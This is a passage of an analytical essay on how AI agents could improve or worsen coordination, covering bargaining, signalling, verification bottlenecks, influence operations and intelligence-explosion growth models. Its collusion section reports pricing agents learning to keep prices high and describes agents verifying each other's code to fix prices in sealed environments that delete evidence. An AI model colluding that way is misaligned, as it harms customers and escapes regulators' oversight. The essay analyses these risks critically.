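*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to guarantee this for an inventor who must reveal an idea to sell it but can't stop the buyer from using it without paying. Both sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they bargain. The system releases the invention and the payment together if they agree, and deletes everything if they don't. In the model, an inventor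 who could earn 40 percent of the invention's value by working alone gets 70 percent through the deal, and the buyer gets the other 30.

People have broken into such hardware before, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers. This works only if the secret is worth less to the providers than what they risk by getting caught stealing it. An agent may also misjudge the invention, but a cap on what the buyer's agent can spend and a minimum that the seller's agent will accept limit most of the damage.

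Forgetting can even benefit the side that forgets. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes a shop whose customer visits on two days and would pay the same amount each day, anywhere from $0 to $100. If the shop remembers a first purchase, it will charge more the next day. The customer expects this and is less willing to buy on the first day, so the shop starts at $30, doubles the price if the customer buys, and earns $45 on average. A shop that provably forgets can charge $50 on both days and earn $50 on average. If Carla's agent forgot each Friday's negotiation, Dev would likewise have less reason to hold out for the sake of future Fridays.

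None of this removes the loss that Myerson and Satterthwaite found. An agent in a sealed environment can examine an invention, but when Dev tells his own delegate that the noise costs him $55, the delegate has no way to check how much he minds a bad night.

Verification would help more. Carla's agent could compare takings on Fridays with and without music, and prove the difference without showing anyone the accounts. The music's value to her would then no longer be private, and the theorem would not apply. Dev could offer data from a sleep tracker, but that would show how long he slept rather than how much he cared. So verification would probably help more in disputes between businesses, which keep accounts, than in disputes between neighbours.

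Committing in advance can also avoid the problem, because the theorem assumes that people can refuse to take part once they know their own values. If everyone on the street joined a scheme before knowing which nights would matter to them, an honest and efficient procedure could pay for itself. The drawback is that Dev would sometimes have to accept a night he would rather have refused. Large markets can instead use a simpler procedure, published by Preston McAfee in 1992, that keeps traders honest and cancels at most the least valuable deal. Losing one deal hardly matters among thousands, but Carla and Dev have only one deal to make.

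Developers could also try to build agents with better motives. *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (2025) models traders who ask how they would fare if everyone behaved as they do. In the model, these traders can avoid some of the losses from private information. But each user may prefer a tougher agent. Hadfield and Koh point out that people gain by sending a delegate who is less desperate to agree than they are, and an AI agent's preferences are easier to set than a human's. If Carla and Dev both choose stubborn agents, they could lose deals they would have made in person.

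### When a whole street has to agree

Now suppose three neighbours can hear the courtyard and all three must consent. The noise costs them $5, $10 and $30, a total of $45, so Carla's $60 could cover it. But each neighbour can block the deal, and each gains by holding out for a larger share.

Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each resident privately enters the least they would accept, and software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone receives the same price, so, Krier argues, overstating doesn't increase anyone's payment and may prevent a deal. This doesn't quite work if everyone must consent. The common price would have to be $30 to satisfy the third neighbour, for a total of $90, which Carla would refuse. The third neighbour's figure also sets the price, so they could gain by claiming $35 if Carla were willing to pay more. Paying each person their own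 stated minimum would reduce the total to $45, but then all three would have a reason to exaggerate.

Krier's other remedy is to charge people a regular fee in proportion to the price they claim. That would deter bluffing, but the people who really can't bear the noise would pay the most.

*The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025) describes a scheme that does not ask people for their private values. Each party pays or receives an amount based on how far its behaviour differs from the average, multiplied by a price tied to an outcome that everyone can observe. For noise, bars louder than average would pay and quieter ones would receive money, at a rate that rose with a public measure of the harm. The payments would balance because differences from an average sum to zero. A regulator would have to impose the scheme, since loud bars would not volunteer for it.

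Bargaining also cannot decide who should have the right in the first place. Krier treats this as a matter for democratic politics, where everyone counts equally regardless of wealth, and hopes AI can improve the democratic process.

The best-known experiment on this tested the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024 in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people might reach agreement through fair discussion. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings to choose a statement, then revised that statement after the members criticised it.

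More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56 percent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, roughly equivalent to four people in a hundred changing sides on an evenly divided question.

Signing a statement had no consequences for these people, so they had little reason to misrepresent their views. If the statement had decided who had to put up with the noise, Dev would have had the same reason to exaggerate as before. The machine seems more useful for finding wording that people already nearly agree on than for dividing up losses.

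Later proposals would remove much of the discussion between people. Krier imagines agents that learn each citizen's values and continuously debate policy with millions of other agents. He cites research in which AI condensed people's choices into a few readable principles that could largely reproduce those choices. But in the Habermas Machine experiments, people learned about one another's concerns by reading the AI's drafts, and some changed their minds. An agent that predicts a citizen's opinion from past choices might represent that opinion accurately and still deprive the citizen of the chance to change it.

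### Deals at other people's expense

Carla and Dev could also agree to turn the loudspeakers towards the street behind. Both would be better off, and their agents would have done their jobs perfectly, but the people who live there would lose sleep without compensation. Krier's answer is to give everyone an agent, with public subsidies for those who can't afford one, so that these residents can bargain too. This helps only if Carla's agent has to negotiate with theirs, which again depends on the residents' rights.

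Collusion between competitors is the most familiar case of this problem. If two bars agree to raise the price of beer, they are coordinating better and their customers are worse off. Price-setting algorithms can produce the same result without any agreement. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent AI agents that repeatedly set prices against one another learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also cite real-world evidence from German petrol stations, which began using algorithmic pricing in 2017.

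One explanation is that the algorithms don't experiment enough. If an algorithm cuts its price, earns less one week by chance and concludes that price cuts are unprofitable, it may never try one again. When every seller's algorithm makes the same mistake, prices stay high. In some of the studies, forcing algorithms to experiment more brings prices back down.

More capable agents might cooperate deliberately instead of learning to do so by accident. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents may be able to read one another's code, so each can cooperate on condition that the other's code does the same. In theory, this allows cooperation even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If the agents set prices for two rival bars, this cooperation would be price-fixing. The bars could also fix prices in a sealed environment that deletes its records, which would leave no evidence there for investigators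 to find.

A helpful coalition can be hard to distinguish from a cartel. Krier welcomes the idea of 10,000 residents whose agents instantly unite and name a single, non-negotiable price for accepting a factory's pollution. If 10,000 landlords did the same to their tenants, most people would want the authorities to step in. Competition law therefore becomes more important as coalitions become easier to form. A measure of coordination that counted only successful agreements would count both coalitions as progress.

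### The last problem to be solved?

A commenter on tailcalled's post expected coordination problems to be solved last, if ever, citing a long history of failure. The strength of that evidence depends on why people failed. If bargaining took too much time, effort or money, AI agents that reduce those demands could change the outcome.

Suppose that meeting, agreeing terms and checking them costs Carla and Dev $40 worth of time and trouble each Friday. Even if they were completely honest, only deals worth more than $40 would be worth making. When bargaining costs a fraction *k* of $100, honest neighbours can keep at most (1 − k)³ of the possible gain, which is 22 percent here. If bargaining were free, they could get 84 percent even while lying to each other. For small disputes between two parties, then, the cost of bargaining, which AI could remove, is a much larger obstacle than the dishonesty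 that would remain.

The commenter probably had larger failures in mind, such as wars. Making talks cheaper should change little there, because governments can already afford as many negotiators as they want, and talks cost very little compared with fighting. Hammond and colleagues trace some avoidable conflicts to uncertainty about what the other side can do and what it wants, which is the same problem as Dev's hidden $40 with far more at stake.

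Schlegel and Sun suggest that delegates that forget could help even here. Each country would let the other's delegate inspect its weapons, the delegates would work out who would win, and the countries would settle on that basis without either learning the other's secrets. Both armies would have to trust the hardware with their most valuable information. The weaker side would also have to trust the stronger one to honour the settlement, since no court could compel it to. Krier recognises a similar problem within countries, since rulers can promise not to abuse their power but nobody above them can enforce the promise. Krier hopes automated auditing and public records would give rulers more to lose by breaking such promises.

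Forethought, a research organisation, expects near-term AI to make it much easier for groups to find deals that benefit everyone and to hold one another to account. One reader replied that the main gain would come from intermediaries that everyone trusts to be neutral. Better models alone won't produce that trust, particularly if one side's government or company built the intermediary.

Krier expects people to let agents settle the office thermostat and household chores first, then parking and town planning, and perhaps one day disputes between states. Most of this progression looks plausible, because courts can still enforce agreements as each step adds more people and money. Agreements between states lack that enforcement, so success with parking would be weak evidence that agents could prevent a war.

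## How AI could make coordination worse

Dev can't prove how badly the late-night music affects him, but he can spend an evening writing to the council about it. The official who reads his letter can tell that he minded enough to give up an evening. If Dev's AI agent writes the letter in ten seconds, the letter no longer shows this. The official also can't tell whether three hundred eloquent complaints came from three hundred tired neighbours or from one with a grudge.

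The coordination implosion that tailcalled described comes from AI making too many errors, but Dev's letter causes trouble because the AI writes it well. AI can also produce competent work faster than people can check it, and it makes lying easier.

### Letters that no longer take effort

Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling explains how effort can reveal ability. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can see whether the applicant has done something that able people find easier. Spence's example was education, and a job application can work the same way.

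Suppose Carla wants a website for her bar. Half of the freelancers who apply are good and would build her a site worth $200, while the other half are bad and would build one worth $100. Other employers compete for the same people, so Carla has to pay a freelancer whatever she believes their site would be worth. Writing an application letter that deals with the details of her job takes a good freelancer $30 worth of effort. It takes a bad one $120 worth, because they struggle to understand what she needs. With AI, it takes either of them $1 worth of effort.

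| | Sends a generic letter | Writes a tailored letter by hand | Everyone sends a tailored letter by AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good freelancer keeps | $100 | $200 − $30 = $170 | $150 − $1 = $149 |
| Poor freelancer keeps | $100 | $200 − $120 = $80 | $150 − $1 = $149 |

When letters take effort to write, good freelancers write them and weak ones don't, so Carla can tell them apart. Once AI writes the letters, the weak freelancers send them too. The letters no longer help Carla tell who is good, so she pays everyone the average, $150.

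So far this does no harm overall. The same people build the same websites, and the average freelancer keeps $149 instead of $135 because nobody spends time on letters. It does harm if good freelancers can find better-paid work elsewhere. If they can earn $160 from old clients, they will work for Carla when they keep $170 but not when they keep $149, so only poor freelancers apply and Carla gets a $100 website.

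In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied a real market of this kind, Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. They used data on 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between 2021 and mid-2024, and had a language model score how well each proposal fitted the job, from 0 to 18.

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a tailored proposal was a sign that a freelancer would do the job well. Freelancers spent only a minute and a half on the average application, but those who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals and more often finished the job with a five-star rating. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, raising a proposal's tailoring score by one standard deviation improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. By 2024 that figure had fallen to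 $14.85. Proposals from the platform's own AI writing tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and a high score no longer predicted a good result. Time spent on the application still did, but employers can't see it.

To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and removed the written proposals from it. In the model, employers then hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. More able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they couldn't win by cutting their prices, which is a milder form of Carla's problem. But the total benefit to employers and freelancers fell by only 1 percent. For employers, a 5 percent fall in wages roughly made up for the worse hires.

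*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) followed the same platform through the launch of its writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52 percent. Employers with recent hiring experience adjusted more than others. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages over the next five months. Both studies suggest that the loss of the signal changed who got the work much more than how much work got done. These are small, one-off jobs, though, and a bad hire for a permanent post would cost more.

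### More work than anyone can check

Carla will find out fairly soon whether her website works. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are more concerned with work whose faults take longer to show. They compare what it costs to have AI do a task with what it costs a person to verify the result:

cost to automate = H / (K × (A + P))

cost to verify = w × t / S

In the first formula, H is the complexity of the task, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the firm's private knowledge. In the second, w is an expert's wage, t is how long it takes to learn the truth, and S is the expert's experience. A compiler reports some coding errors within milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound. More computing power lowers the first cost but not the second.

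Suppose an agent writes a code change for $8 and Ben needs $20 worth of time to check it. If computing power doubles three times, the agent's price falls to $1, and a checked change costs $21 instead of $28. Skipping the check used to save 71 percent of the total and now saves 95 percent, so a company that insists on checking will find it harder to match the prices of one that doesn't. Ben's time also limits the volume. If each check takes half an hour, he can approve at most 80 changes in a forty-hour week, however many the agents write.

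Checking AI output could even become harder. Experts gain their experience by doing ordinary work early in their careers, and Catalini and colleagues call the loss of that work the "missing junior loop". Employers who stop hiring juniors save money now but have fewer people who can do the checking later.

AI could do the checking, but Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker built like the agent it checks will have the same blind spots. If an agent gets 10 percent of changes wrong and an independent checker misses 10 percent of those errors, 1 percent of all changes contain an undetected error. If the checker shares the agent's blind spots and misses 80 percent of the errors, that rises to 8 percent. Using a different model as the checker should help, since Bertalanič and Fortuna got more independent answers from teams that mixed models.

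Part of the bottleneck in this theory comes from its definitions. When a machine can perform a check, such as running a code test, Catalini and colleagues reclassify the check as execution. "Verification" then covers only the checks that machines can't do, so it will look like a bottleneck however much checking AI takes over. Clark, in *Import AI 447*, enjoyed the ideas but suspected that AI had written some of the economic theory, and added that "there's no real way to know". His suspicion is a small example of the problem the theory describes, since a reader would have to work through the equations to find out how much they add.

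Software security offers better evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its models to find security flaws. Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of flaws found in open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck.

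| Status in early November 2026 | Flaws |
| --- | --- |
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Listed individually in the ledger | 7,349 |
| – duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| – not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| – reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| – marked fixed | 217 |

According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the total grew by 11,813 between early September and early November, while the number of fixes grew by 15.

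The ledger probably overstates the backlog. Anthropic updates it only occasionally, and VulnCheck itself has counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number marked fixed in the ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German reply to VulnCheck, points out that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly repair. Maintainers also have to write and release a repair after confirming a flaw, so checking accounts for only part of the delay.

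But Anthropic has the same difficulty itself. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 possible flaws, of which Anthropic's staff had reviewed about 6,000. The company now offers maintainers a faster service without human review. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not security flaws and six were real but minor. Anthropic says that AI-written reports have gone from mostly "slop" to high quality. That may well be true, but the burden could still grow, because a maintainer can discard an obviously bad report in seconds but has to investigate a plausible one.

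Colleagues can also shift work onto each other. If Ana saves an hour by forwarding an AI report she hasn't read, and Ben spends two hours discovering that it is wrong, their company has lost an hour, even though Ana appears more productive. Team Agent's comments about imaginary errors wasted developers' time at Google in the same way. Catalini and colleagues fear a "hollow economy" in which such losses accumulate while measured output keeps rising.

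### Cheaper lies

Ana's report wastes Ben's time by accident, but cheaper writing also helps people who mislead others on purpose. If a fraudulent message has a one in a thousand chance of earning $500, it earns 50 cents on average. Sending it loses money if writing it takes $5 worth of time, but makes an average profit of 49 cents if AI can write it for a cent.

A similar calculation applies to political influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two of them. Stories placed in established media seem to have reached more people than posts from fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

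Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

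The Russian operators set up a research centre in Latin America and recruited local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for and who wrote much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT to help produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these fabrications spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials publicly denied them. But according to NPR, the operators seem to have used ChatGPT mostly for reports to their superiors.

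OpenAI concluded that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Material that AI could produce in bulk, such as comments, achieved little. The successes relied on things that still took work, such as winning over an editor or running an office. Even an elaborate operation could fail to find an audience, as did the fake think tank described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

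This is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it has caught, and operators who run a downloadable model on their own computers don't need an OpenAI account. Fakes can also do damage without persuading anyone. If people know that AI can forge a leaked document, a politician can more easily dismiss a real one.

### Filters, fees and reputations

tailcalled hoped that rationing would contain spam, but the usual first defence is a filter. Suppose the council receives 100 genuine complaints and 900 fakes, and its AI filter blocks 99 percent of the fakes and 1 percent of the genuine letters. The official reads 99 genuine letters and 9 fakes, which is manageable. If AI then multiplies the fakes by a hundred, the same filter lets through 900, and genuine letters make up only a tenth of the pile. To restore the old balance, the filter would have to block 99.99 percent.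 Filtering therefore wins only while its error rate falls as fast as the volume of fakes rises.

That is realistic where the filter can test something besides the wording. A report of a software flaw could include a short program that triggers the flaw, which the maintainer's computer could run before anyone reads the report. Someone would still have to judge whether the flaw matters for security, but the test would remove many of the false reports.

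A filter that relies only on the text is much weaker, because the sender can use the same kind of model to rewrite a message until it passes. In hiring, the text may not even contain the information the filter needs. Galdin and Silbert found that proposals varied more after ChatGPT than before, so employers could still tell them apart, but the differences were no longer related to how well the freelancer would do the job.

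Fees and quotas don't depend on reading the text. A charge of $1 per message would end fraud that earns an average of 50 cents per message, and Dev would still be willing to pay it to complain about the music. Freelancer.com already had a quota. Cui and colleagues report that free members could apply for six jobs a month and that $8.95 bought a hundred applications. But the average number of applications per coding job in Galdin and Silbert's data rose from 29 to 63 after ChatGPT appeared. Nine cents an application is little to pay for a chance at a job worth about $100, and the platform offered its AI writing tool only to members on the plans with the largest quotas.

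A higher fee would reduce the number of applications, but it wouldn't help Carla tell who is good, because good and poor freelancers would pay the same. A refundable deposit could help her. Suppose each freelancer puts $200 in escrow and loses it if the job goes badly. If good freelancers satisfy Carla nine times in ten and poor ones four times in ten, the deposit costs a good freelancer $20 on average and a poor one $120. Pretending to be good raises a poor freelancer's pay by only $100, so the poor ones stop pretending, as they did when letters took effort. But the scheme requires someone impartial to decide whether the job went badly, and it shuts out good freelancers who don't have $200 to spare.

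Quotas and deposits work only if one person can't pose as a hundred, so they depend on verified identity. Identity checks would probably have exposed the seven invented Iranian journalists. They would have been less effective against the Russian research centre, because its local staff were real people acting in good faith.

As employers on Freelancer.com paid less attention to proposals, they relied more on reputation. The correlation between a freelancer's reputation score and hearing back rose by 22 percent. Cui and colleagues point out that this favours established freelancers. Reputation also may not be a good substitute for proposals. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers could see about a freelancer apart from the proposal, including reputation, explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. More than four in five of the freelancers who applied after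 ChatGPT appeared had never won a job on the platform, so they had no record there.

Recipients can also decide how much they receive. Anthropic sends its unreviewed reports only to projects that ask for them, and its *OSS Scanner* recommends the service to projects that can already keep up with serious reports. This protects overwhelmed maintainers, but their software may contain just as many flaws, and attackers can also use AI to look for those flaws.

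### Gains in one place, damage in another

Project Glasswing probably both helps and harms. A company like Microsoft can run the model on its own code and has paid staff to sort through the findings. A volunteer who receives similar findings has to sort through them alone, perhaps after a day at another job.

The customer support firm that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied knew its workers and could see which of their answers solved customers' problems, whereas an employer on Freelancer.com chooses among dozens of strangers and learns how good one is only after hiring that person. AI is therefore most likely to improve coordination in organisations that know their members and can see results quickly. It will probably do the most damage where anyone can send in material, as in job markets, public consultations and volunteer projects.

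None of the measured damage comes close to an implosion, but even moderate damage could change how people organise their work. In Coase's theory, a firm grows when managing people becomes cheaper relative to using the market. If AI makes it easier to pass Ana's fix to a colleague and harder to judge a stranger's application, companies have a reason to keep more work in-house and to fill vacancies through people they already know. Bargaining agents that cut the cost of contracts would push the other way, though a good price is little help if the freelancer does bad work.

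## Whether better coordination would bring runaway growth or a one-off gain

Suppose AI helps coordination far more than it harms it, and fixes like Ana's soon reach everyone who needs them. Output would rise, but it might rise once and then stop. It would be an explosion only if each gain helped produce another at least as large.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a similar condition for the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1. In Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until his team shut it down. With k slightly below 1, it would have levelled off.

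The same arithmetic applies to coordination. Suppose a new tool saves a company 100 hours, and the staff spend those hours improving the tool. If the improvements save another 50 hours, which lead to another 25, and so on, k is 0.5. The total savings can never exceed 100/(1 − k), or 200 hours. With a k of 0.9, the limit is 1,000 hours. The feedback loop makes the savings grow without limit only if k is 1 or more.

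### The bound on a one-off gain

If the staff spend the saved time on their ordinary work instead, k is zero and the total gain is easy to work out. Suppose a share c of working time goes on coordination and AI makes coordination s times faster. Work that used to take an hour now takes (1 − c) + c/s hours, so output rises by a factor of:

1/((1 − c) + c/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

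| Share of time spent on coordination | Output if coordination is ten times faster | Output if coordination is free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |

Half may be realistic for many office workers, since those in the Copilot trial spent 11.7 hours a week on email, not counting meetings, but it is far too high for bricklayers.

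A one-off doubling of output per person would still be a large gain. American output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year over the long run, which doubles it every 35 years. If AI doubled it in ten years, growth would average about 7 percent a year, and people living through that decade might well call it an explosion. Growth would then fall back to its old rate.

The formula counts only time, but coordination also affects what people do with their time. If a quarter of the remaining work repeats what somebody else has already done, and AI prevents that too, output rises to 2.7 times its original level instead of doubling. Effortless coordination would also make new projects possible. Five hundred hospitals running one trial together can detect a rare side effect that five hundred separate trials would miss. So the formula gives a limit on how much faster people could do their present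 work, but not on what else they could achieve.

### When the bottleneck moves

The formula also assumes that people can put the saved time to equally good use, which can be difficult, for example in science. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research, but 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

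Suppose a laboratory produces ten hypotheses a month and can test eight. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses, the laboratory still tests eight, and its backlog grows by twelve a month instead of two. It gains only if it gets better at choosing which eight to test.

Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46 percent of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. James Zou of Stanford University, who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that machines can so far automate only a few kinds of real experiment, mostly in chemistry.

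The survey relies on scientists' own estimates, and Codreanu and colleagues recruited them through online panels, which may attract heavy users of AI. It also covers every use of AI in research, of which coordination is only a small part. But a laboratory that shared its ideas perfectly would face the same shortage of experiments.

A bottleneck may not last, because extra money does the most good there. Yudkowsky points out that most laboratories close at night, so something other than equipment must be limiting their work. If AI supplied the thinking they lack, they could run their equipment around the clock and then buy more. This would help less in astronomy or particle physics, where scientists already use every minute of instrument time. New instruments also take much longer to build than new software, which slows any feedback loop that depends on them.

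### The telegraph and the mobile phone

The gains from earlier advances in communication look much more like a single step than runaway growth. Before the transatlantic telegraph opened in July 1866, news of cotton prices in Liverpool took about ten days to reach New York by steamship. The telegraph cut the delay to about a day. In *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (2018), Claudia Steinwender compared daily records from before and after the change. She found that the average gap between cotton prices in the two cities fell by about a third, and that exporters matched their shipments more closely to demand in Liverpool. She estimated that the benefit was about as large as that of abolishing a 6 percent tariff.

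*The Digital Provide* (Jensen 2007) studied sardine fishing in Kerala, India, where mobile phone coverage arrived in stages between 1997 and 2001. Before they had phones, fishers nearly always sold their catch on their home beach, and on some days they threw fish away while buyers a few miles along the coast went without. With phones, they could find out while still at sea which beach had buyers. The waste, which had been 5 to 8 percent of the catch, practically disappeared. Fishers' profits rose by 8 percent and consumers paid 4 percent less.

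Because phone coverage reached different parts of the coast at different times, Jensen could be fairly sure that the phones caused the change. But once every fish had a buyer, faster phones could not reduce waste further. Each study follows one product for a few years, so neither could have detected slower effects, such as companies reorganising around the telegraph. The studies are good evidence that the direct gain is limited, but weak evidence about any feedback that might follow.

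### Loops that could keep the gains coming

The bug-recording system improves as more people use it, which may attract more users. Suppose each colleague has a one in a thousand chance of having already solved Ben's bug. In a company of 100 developers, there is about a 10 percent chance that somebody has solved it. With 1,000 developers the chance is 63 percent, and with 10,000 it is almost certain that somebody has. The first tenfold increase makes Ben more than six times as likely to find a solution, while later increases help mainly with rarer bugs.

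The support assistant fits this pattern, since it helped most with moderately rare problems. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured what workers gained from having it, not whether that gain grew with the number of users. They were concerned that top performers would contribute fewer new solutions, in which case the gain could even shrink as more workers used the assistant.

Connecting more people could also produce more ideas. Ord describes a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, and the resulting technology fed more people. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age, and found that those with more people had generally developed more advanced technology by 1500. AI translation and search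 could connect isolated groups, which would bring more people into contact without population growth. But this can continue only until everyone is in contact, and better technology no longer drives population growth as it did in Kremer's account, because richer countries now tend to have fewer children.

Economists often describe the growth of ideas with this equation:

dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

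A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and θ is a constant that reflects how productive they are. The exponent λ again measures the returns to working in parallel, and when it is below 1, researchers partly repeat one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

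*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate of 3.1 for β in the economy as a whole, assuming that λ is 1. If better coordination permanently doubled what every researcher achieved, growth would double at first, then return to its old rate as ideas became harder to find. Technology would end up 2^(1/3.1), or about 1.25, times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. So even making research permanently faster would bring a one-off gain unless something kept increasing the supply of researchers.

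AI could do that, because higher output can pay for more chips and therefore more copies of the AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both this economic loop and a technological loop in which advances in one field of research help others. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research elsewhere produces infinite growth within six years. This growth is driven by automation, though. Better coordination alone would raise output once and so pay for only one increase in research.

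Better coordination could also help people build better coordination tools. Cursor's replacement for Git, which lets far more agents change the same code, may help engineers build its successor. This loop has the least evidence, mostly arguments about history. Yudkowsky considers whether people achieve so much more than chimpanzees mainly because they can share knowledge. Better communication might add little if language was a threshold that people crossed long ago. But people may be only 1 percent of the way past that threshold, and the printing press seems to have brought large gains long after writing did.

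A 1999 chess game illustrates the limits of human coordination. More than 50,000 people played as a team against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, choosing their moves by vote. The team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but it lost. A player who had analysed a position could only describe the analysis to the others in words, whereas an AI system could copy its entire state to a hundred others. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which makes the defeat weaker evidence of those limits.

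Each gain from better coordination is in a sense one-off, because a tool like the printing press can only be invented once. Growth continues if people keep inventing new tools, and it accelerates only if each invention makes the next one easier by more than the rise in difficulty of the inventions that remain. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens with coordination tools.

### The loop through AI research

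The best candidate for a k above 1 is AI research, because its product can do more of the same research. In the growth equation, let A now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing. Suppose AI copies do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. Doubling the efficiency then doubles the number of copies that can run, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation, as Ord does, gives a growth rate of:

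growth rate = θ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

As the software improves, growth slows if λ is smaller than β and speeds up if λ is larger. The table assumes that β is 0.6 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

| λ | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | A quarter of the original | 3.5 years | 20 years |
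| 0.6 | Unchanged | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.8 | Four times the original | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

In the bottom row, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before. According to the equation, infinitely many doublings would take 7.7 years in total, though a real system would hit some limit first. The top and bottom rows differ only in how well the copies work in parallel, so if better coordination raised λ from 0.4 to 0.8, it would turn a process that fizzles out into an intelligence explosion.

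Not every improvement in coordination would do this. A better archive that made research twice as fast for a team of any size would double θ but leave λ unchanged, so growth would jump once and then slow as before. A tool raises λ only if it cuts the waste that increases with the number of agents, as when many get stuck on the same bug. With a λ of 0.4, 10,000 copies do research 40 times as fast as one copy. With the archive, they would be 80 times as fast as one copy without it, while raising λ to 0.8 instead would make them about 1,600 times as fast.

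Ord's measured range of 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of agents includes 0.6, but this means little because 0.6 is only an example. Returns to a team working on one problem for a few hours may also differ from returns to research over several years.

A single value of λ may not hold for very large numbers of researchers. Today's engineers couldn't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of them joined it, because they have to find, install and test one improvement after another. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, concludes that the amount of research effort anyone can use at a given time has a limit. Raising that limit takes "parallelization technology", which includes tools for coordinating agents as well as simulators that let engineers test many changes at once.

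| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens once AI does the research |
| --- | --- |
| At least as fast as the supply of research effort | The explosion goes ahead as in the standard equation |
| More slowly than that, but faster than the technology under study | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Faster growth, but no lasting acceleration |

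Trammell expects a large jump in coordination when AI takes over from human researchers, because copies of an AI can easily share what they know. But a fast-growing population of copies would soon reach the limit set by that new level of coordination, so coordination would have to keep improving for the explosion to continue.

Trammell says researchers have barely studied how fast coordination could improve, and suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time to find the group size at which extra agents start to duplicate work. Researchers could then repeat the test with better coordination tools and see how much that size changes.

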